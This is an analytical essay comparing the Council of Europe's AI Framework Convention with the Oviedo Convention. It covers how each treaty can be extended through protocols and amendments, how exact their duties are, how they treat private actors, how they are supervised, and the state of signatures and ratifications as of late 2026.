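Jasper Finke, who led Germany's delegation, has given a practical reason for the treaty's abstract principles. The negotiators had only about a year and a half, he said, and "if you want to be more specific, you need more time." He was speaking in a personal capacity in a May 2025 session recorded in Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025). The technology was also changing as the negotiators worked, and the European Union was still negotiating its own AI Act. Political leaders added to the pressure at their 2023 summit by committing to finish the treaty "as a priority", according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence*.

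Time pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because the ministers had asked for general principles before the drafting began. More time also does not guarantee more detail, since Oviedo's drafters spent about four years on their text and still left several difficult subjects to protocols or national law.

Finke also pointed out that a global approach meant accommodating more interests, and Hernández Ramos emphasizes this point most. Some legal ideas well established in Europe, such as applying fundamental rights between private parties, were not part of the legal systems of some non-European participants. The negotiators therefore looked for common ground, which they could express as principles but not as detailed rights. They also had to adopt the text by consensus. The treatment of private companies nearly prevented an agreement, and they settled that question only on the last evening.

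His 22-page article on the treaty's design does not mention Oviedo. This counts against the idea that Oviedo was an important model during the negotiations, although he wrote the article afterwards and was not trying to list every precedent. Thomas Schneider, who chaired CAI from April 2022 to September 2024, used a different comparison. In a presentation in Luxembourg, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Schneider, 2024), he compared AI with the engine-driven machines of the 19th century. Engines replaced repetitive physical labour, and AI is now replacing repetitive cognitive labour.

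Schneider also said, at an event covered in *AI Governance Day*, a publication of the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, that the AI treaty's drafters did not set out "to create new human rights" and wanted to ensure that existing protections apply where people use AI. This aim was more modest than that of Oviedo's drafters, who had turned existing rights into specific medical rules.

Oviedo may still have influenced the treaty indirectly. CAI built on the Feasibility Study, and some of CAI's members may well have had Oviedo in mind when they discussed further instruments. But the negotiators' reasons would have led them to a general treaty even without Oviedo. Disagreement had also pushed Oviedo's drafters toward a general treaty in the 1990s. Finke expected the AI treaty's principles to become more specific through national legislation and further work by CAI.

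## How the AI treaty can be extended, compared with Oviedo

The Council of Europe's AI treaty has no article on protocols, whereas Oviedo's Article 31 provides for protocols in specific fields and settles who may join them. The AI treaty has only two short references to additions. Its preamble recognises that "further instruments" may supplement the treaty, and Article 23 lists "possible supplementation" among the matters for the Conference of the Parties. States can still write protocols to the AI treaty, but they would have to agree on the terms each time.

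| | Oviedo Convention | AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the subject | None | Article 2 defines an AI system |
| Duties | Often exact conditions | Mostly general aims, with the means left to states |
| Prohibitions | Several, including creating embryos for research | None; each party assesses whether it needs bans |
| Private actors | No separate regime | Each party chooses how to cover them |
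| Protocols | Article 31 | No article |
| Amendments | Need five acceptances and apply only to parties that accept | Need acceptance by every party |
| Reservations | Allowed where an existing law conflicts with a provision | One only, for federal states |
| Supervision | Explanations at the Secretary General's request | Regular reports to the Conference of the Parties; national oversight bodies |
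| Interpretation by a court | Advisory opinions from the European Court of Human Rights | None |
| States outside the Council of Europe | May join; none has signed | May join; five have signed |
| Entry into force | Five ratifications, four by member states | Five ratifications, three by member states |

### Protocols and amendments

States can legally add protocols to the AI treaty even though it has no article on them. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention has no such article either, only a clause on supplementation much like the AI treaty's, and states have added two protocols to it. On this point, the AI treaty is closer to the cybercrime convention than to Oviedo.

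The Oviedo Convention gives a standing committee the job of examining proposed protocols and reviewing the convention. The AI treaty has no similar procedure and sets no date for a review. Its Conference of the Parties meets when the Secretary General finds it necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for a meeting. Only parties are members, so the Conference cannot begin work until the treaty is in force.

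One possible advantage of the open procedure is that an AI protocol could admit states that had not joined the main treaty. Oviedo requires states to ratify the convention itself first, which keeps Germany and the United Kingdom out of even the cloning protocol.

Amending the AI treaty will be harder than amending Oviedo. Suppose most parties wanted to ban a particular use of AI. Under Oviedo's rules, the ban could take effect among the willing parties once five of them had accepted it. Under Article 28 of the AI treaty, any one party could block it for everyone, and each new party is another that could refuse. This rule protects non-European parties, which have no seat in the Committee of Ministers, the body that must approve amendments. It also keeps the text the same for all parties. But it makes a protocol the more realistic way to add binding rules, since only the states that want a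 protocol need to accept it.

The Conference can also make recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. It could use them to explain how an article applies to a new kind of AI system, without an amendment.

### What the treaty requires

Article 2 of the AI treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. Oviedo does not define biology or medicine, the fields it covers.

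Oviedo is much more exact than the AI treaty about what people may and may not do. A researcher can check a study against the five conditions in Oviedo's Article 16. Article 8 of the AI treaty instead calls for "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". Under Article 12, states are to promote reliability "as appropriate", and Article 13 merely calls on them to enable supervised testing environments.

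The articles on remedies are somewhat firmer. If a public authority uses an AI system to reject someone's claim for benefits, that person should be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest the decision. But a state has to provide remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations already require them, and in a way that is consistent with its legal system. Article 16, on risk management, is the most detailed. Its seven requirements include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use.

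Oviedo prohibits genetic discrimination, choosing a child's sex for non-medical reasons, creating embryos for research and making money from the human body as such. The AI treaty prohibits no specific use of AI. Article 16(4) instead requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. One party could therefore ban live facial recognition in public places while another allowed it, and both could comply with that paragraph.

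The AI treaty excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### The private-sector option

Oviedo's rules on consent and research apply equally to public hospitals and private clinics. Its ban on financial gain covers companies, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the convention.

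Under Article 3 of the AI treaty, parties must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the treaty's main chapters (II to VI) to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. It may not use either option to limit its existing human rights obligations.

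By 23 October 2026 three signatories had made such declarations, according to the Dutch government's database page on the treaty. Norway and the European Union will apply the main chapters to private actors, the EU through its AI Act and other EU law. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures instead, but its declaration largely repeats the wording of Article 3 and names no specific measure.

The EU's choice will probably change little for companies. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the treaty on the EU's behalf, specifies that the EU will implement it exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law.

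### Criticism and the drafters' reply

The most common criticisms are that the duties are too vague and that the treaty covers companies too loosely. In March 2024, just before the final round of negotiations, the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that states would apply the provisions differently because they were so general and largely declaratory. Swissinfo described the treaty as aimed more at the public sector and as giving signatories wide scope in how they carry it out. CAIDP, a group that campaigns on AI policy, had already objected in January 2023 to the exclusion of civil society organisations from the drafting group.

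In the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the AI treaty, the drafters reply that they wanted flexibility because the parties have different legal systems and people use AI in a very wide variety of settings. Many articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state with suitable laws can rely on them instead of passing new ones. The measures must also match the severity and probability of the harm. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part in the committee as observers.

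The variety of AI systems is a good reason for flexibility, since a rule strict enough for a system that advises judges on bail would be far too strict for a spam filter. But it does not explain why the treaty has no prohibitions, since the drafters could have banned a few uses and left the rest flexible, as Oviedo's drafters did with embryos. Nor does it explain why a bank and a government agency that use the same system could face different rules. Politics better explains the private-sector option, since governments nearly failed to agree on how to treat companies.

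The phrase "adopt or maintain" also lets a state ratify the treaty without changing anything. That would sometimes be reasonable, but where existing law is weak, other parties would have to notice the problem in the state's reports.

Looser duties made the AI treaty easier to sign. The United Kingdom, which stayed out of Oviedo because of a precise rule on embryos, signed the AI treaty on the day it opened but has not ratified it.

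The AI treaty needs fewer reservations than Oviedo because a government can usually protect a particular national law by choosing how to carry out the treaty's general duties. Oviedo's parties have used reservations to protect such laws. Article 34 of the AI treaty allows only one reservation, for federal states. Under it, the central government must apply the treaty but need only encourage its constituent states to act where they have jurisdiction.

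### Supervision

The AI treaty provides stronger international supervision than Oviedo. Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and private actors, first within two years of joining and then periodically. Under Oviedo, a party has to explain its law only if the Secretary General asks. The AI treaty also requires each party to have at least one independent oversight body with adequate powers and resources. The Conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but the treaty gives it no power to penalise a party.

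Oviedo requires more of national legal systems than the AI treaty does. The treaty requires "accessible and effective remedies", within the limits already described, but unlike Oviedo, it has no articles on compensation or sanctions.

No court has a special role in interpreting the AI treaty. Parties that disagree must negotiate or use another peaceful means, which can include the Conference. The United States and Japan were very unlikely to accept opinions from a European court that has no jurisdiction over them. The lack of such opinions matters little in practice, since the Strasbourg court declined to answer the first request it received under Oviedo. People in Council of Europe member states can still complain to that court about a use of AI that violates the European Convention on Human Rights.

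### Signatures and ratifications

The AI treaty is not yet in force. It has 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe member states, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the European Union. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina, the first member state to ratify, followed on 28 October, as the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records. The Council of Europe's November list contains no further signatures or ratifications of the treaty.

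None of the EU's 27 member states has signed the AI treaty. The AI Act already sets common rules on much of what the treaty covers, and the treaty could affect those rules. Under EU law, this gives the EU the exclusive power to conclude the treaty, so the Council of the European Union decided that "only the Union should become a party".

That decision makes entry into force harder. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. The three must therefore come from the 19 member states outside the EU, all of which have signed except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. After Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification, the treaty needs three more, including at least two by member states. The third could come from a country such as Canada or Japan.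 Four of the first five states to ratify Oviedo (Denmark, Greece, Slovakia and Slovenia) are now in the EU, so the AI treaty could not have relied on the same group.

The AI treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which starts with the fifth ratification. A fifth ratification on 15 December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027, about 31 months after it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Oviedo took about 32 months. A fifth ratification in January 2027 would bring the AI treaty into force on 1 May, still three days faster than Oviedo. But the treaty gained only two ratifications in its first 27 months, so it will probably take longer than Oviedo did.

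Switzerland is unlikely to help soon. Its communications office has scheduled a public consultation for spring 2027 on the bill to implement the Council of Europe treaty.

After the treaty enters into force, the parties must agree by consensus on rules of procedure for the Conference of the Parties, and the EU will ask for 27 votes, one for each member state. If all the other current signatories joined with one vote each, the EU would have 27 votes out of 47. The other parties may well object. If they do, the European Commission is supposed to propose allowing EU member states to join the treaty alongside the EU.

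### What exists in place of protocols

So far, the Council of Europe has filled in the details with non-binding texts. The most developed is HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which CAI adopted in November 2024. An organisation using HUDERIA first examines the system and its context to decide whether a fuller assessment is needed. It then consults people the system may affect, assesses how serious and likely the harms are, and plans how to prevent or reduce them.

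HUDERIA turns the general duty in Article 16 of the AI treaty into steps that someone can follow, which is some of what the transplantation protocol does for Oviedo's Article 19. But no party has to use HUDERIA, and the treaty does not mention it.

A recommendation on AI and education followed in September 2026. Such recommendations do not bind governments, but they need no ratification and can address all 46 member states, including those in the EU. By comparison, six states have ratified Oviedo's genetic testing protocol in 18 years. However, recommendations to member states do not address countries outside the Council of Europe, such as Canada and Japan.

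The Council's bioethics committee, which is responsible for Oviedo, has worked on AI in health care, including its effects on the relationship between doctors and patients. States could probably adopt a binding text on this subject as an Oviedo protocol, independently of the AI treaty, because Article 31 allows protocols that apply Oviedo's principles in specific fields of medicine. Only Oviedo's parties could ratify it, though, which would exclude Germany, the United Kingdom and every non-European signatory of the AI treaty.

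Protocols to the AI treaty could cover many subjects. The treaty's explanatory report lists Parliamentary Assembly texts from 2020 on AI in criminal justice, health care and employment, and on autonomous vehicles and brain-computer interfaces. More recently, the Assembly's equality committee warned that AI can make discrimination faster and harder to notice, and asked for tighter rules to protect women and girls, according to PACE. But the Council of Europe has announced no protocol to the AI treaty, whereas the Committee of Ministers ordered Oviedo's first protocols before anyone had drafted the main treaty.

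The EU's 2026 decision leaves open whether the EU, its member states or both would join any future Council of Europe agreement on AI. France or Germany might therefore be able to ratify a protocol, even though neither can currently join the main treaty.

For now, national governments have to supply most of the detail. The planned Swiss bill will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, and the government wants any further legislation to be as sector-specific as possible. It is also considering voluntary industry commitments, codes of ethics and technical standards, which officials and advisers discussed at a meeting in February, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). Switzerland had to compare its organ donation law with a detailed protocol and enter reservations where the two differed, but there is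 no such protocol for AI.
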